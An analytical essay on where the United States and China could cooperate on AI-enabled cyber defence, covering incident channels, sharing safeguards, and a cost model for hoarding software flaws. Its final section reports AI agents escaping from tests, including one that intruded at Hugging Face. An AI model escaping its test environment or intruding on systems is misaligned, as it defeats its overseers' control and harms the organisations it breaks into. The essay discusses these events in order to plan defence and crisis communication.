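*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether cooperation between rivals such as the United States and China would make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. It concludes that rivals can more easily work together on common procedures and ways to verify claims about AI systems than on shared infrastructure and tests of models.

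Their paper covers AI safety research in general. The table applies similar reasoning to cyber defence and starts with what would help an attacker least.

| What to share | How it could help an attacker | Safer way to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about incidents | Reveals which intrusions the defender has noticed | Say what to block, but not how the defender noticed |
| Methods for building safeguards | May show how to get around them | Share training methods, but not the settings of a classifier in use |
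| Tests of hacking ability | Shows how to get the most out of a model | Share scores and general methods, but not the tasks or best prompts |
| Unfixed flaws | Supplies a way in | Tell only those who can fix or contain the flaw |
| Access to the strongest models | Supplies new exploits on demand | Offer a service that repairs code for its verified owner |

An incident alert can be as short as the address of a server that an attacker is using, which others can then block. But Cary and Del Rosso warn that a large shared database of intrusions would reveal to a rival's spies which of their operations defenders had spotted. Alerts about criminals carry less of this risk. The two countries would also need to agree on what counts as an AI incident, which Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could do without revealing secrets.

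The United States has shared safeguards with a rival before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets, and neither country wanted the other to have an accident. Hedlin wants Washington to do the same with China for safer open-weight models, sharing new ways to remove a model's hacking ability or to add safeguards that users cannot easily strip out.

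The comparison is encouraging, but a government that wants to hack its rivals can apply the method to the models it publishes and keep an unrestricted model for itself. Sharing the method would therefore do more to stop criminals than to stop government hackers.

Hacking tests are riskier to share because a good tester tries to find out the most a model can do. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a way to get better answers and is now part of how some models work. A similar trick for hacking would be useful to an attacker. Rivals could more safely cooperate on checking whether tests are reliable, or on testing models for something less sensitive, such as biased answers.

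Even a service that returned only patches would need limits, because a user could submit someone else's code and learn from the patch where the flaw was. The provider would have to check that the user maintained the code, or send the patch only to the code's maintainers.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, the two countries' leaders agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement set a useful limit but did not cover attacks on computer systems.

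Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, announced in *Urgent* (2026) that the two countries would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. It said the "next round" of the dialogue would take place in November. According to China's account of the talks, cited in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

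The White House announced the same two arrangements. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", although Xinhua kept to "artificial intelligence". This difference is harmless, but officials using an emergency channel will need to agree on more important terms. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

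In September, the channel had therefore been announced but was not yet working. To make it work, each government would have to name people who answer at any hour, decide what they may disclose, and give them a way to reach the companies that run the models. The two governments would also need to practise using it. By contrast, Chinese researchers already send reports to Linux maintainers, who can act on them the same day, and Microsoft sends Chinese security companies descriptions of flaws in its products.

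On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The UN could include countries that have no seat in talks between Washington and Beijing. But his call is not binding, and the UN's record on cyber attacks is discouraging. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* recounts that states agreed on norms for behaviour in cyberspace a decade ago and have rarely faced consequences for breaking them. When the EU and several developing countries wanted a UN working group to prioritise AI threats, the United States and Israel opposed going into detail. The UN has since created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but neither has enforcement powers.

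### Why promises about hacking are hard to believe

Sceptics doubt that any agreement could restrain the two governments. Exploits are harder to inspect than missiles because they are small files that an agency can copy and hide. If Chinese hackers break into an American power company, Beijing can deny that they work for the state. Washington may have proof but withhold it to avoid revealing how it watches the hackers. The verification methods that Bucknall and colleagues recommend for joint research could measure how much computing power a data centre uses, but could not show that an intelligence agency has no exploits for Linux.

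Each government also gains from flaws in the other's systems. But when both countries run the same software, a government that keeps a flaw secret leaves its own hospitals and banks exposed. Suppose the flaw is worth *V* to its spies, and an attack through it would do *D* in damage to the country. If *q* is the chance that someone else finds and uses the flaw before the maker fixes it, reporting the flaw is better when *qD* exceeds *V*.

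As an invented example, let *V* be 10 and *D* be 100. If *q* is 5%, the country's expected loss from secrecy is 5, so the government does better to keep the flaw secret. If *q* rises to 20%, the expected loss is 20, and the government should report the flaw. AI probably raises *q*, because if one model can find a flaw, so can others. Stanley's worry about embargoes is therefore also an argument against hoarding flaws, and it applies to both governments even if neither trusts the other.

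This argument has limits. If only China uses a program, *D* is close to zero for the United States, so it has no selfish reason to report a flaw in that program. A government may also respond to a higher *q* by using its exploits sooner. And an agency whose models find hundreds of flaws could report most of them, win some goodwill, and still keep enough for spying. Governments may therefore report more flaws in shared software out of self-interest, but they will still hack each other.

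### Attacks that neither government ordered

Supporters of cooperation reply that attacks by criminals and by AI agents acting on their own also harm both countries. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that in May 2026 Google confirmed the first known case of a criminal using AI to find and exploit a zero-day, which let the attacker get past two-factor authentication. Criminals who can do this will find victims in both countries.

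The two governments have worked together against crime before, and have agreed to combat cryptocurrency money laundering. But their interests only partly overlap, because a government may tolerate a gang that attacks only foreigners, or hire its members for espionage. They are most likely to cooperate against gangs that attack both countries, and less likely to do so when one government would have to arrest people useful to it.

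Runaway agents are a better case for cooperation because nobody gains from them. The intrusion at Hugging Face was one example, and *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* reports that Anthropic and independent researchers have disclosed others in which agents escaped from tests. If the victim in July had been a Chinese bank, Beijing could easily have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack. Hugging Face and OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to work out what had happened, even though both are American companies with no reason to suspect each other of espionage.

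A channel between the governments could shorten that week, or at least stop officials from retaliating during it. But a government caught spying could also use it to blame an agent that had escaped from a test, so the other side would need something it could check. A warning to the Chinese bank, like the one OpenAI gave Hugging Face, could list the stolen passwords and the addresses of the machines the agent had used. The bank could compare the list with its own records, cancel the passwords and block the machines, whether or not it believed the explanation.

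Such a message would barely help an attacker, since the bank would already be a victim and the passwords would soon stop working. AI companies in both countries could exchange emergency contacts without waiting for their governments to define an incident. The US government could help by stating in advance that such warnings never need an export licence, and the Chinese government could help by promising not to punish a company that warns a foreign victim before it tells the ministry.
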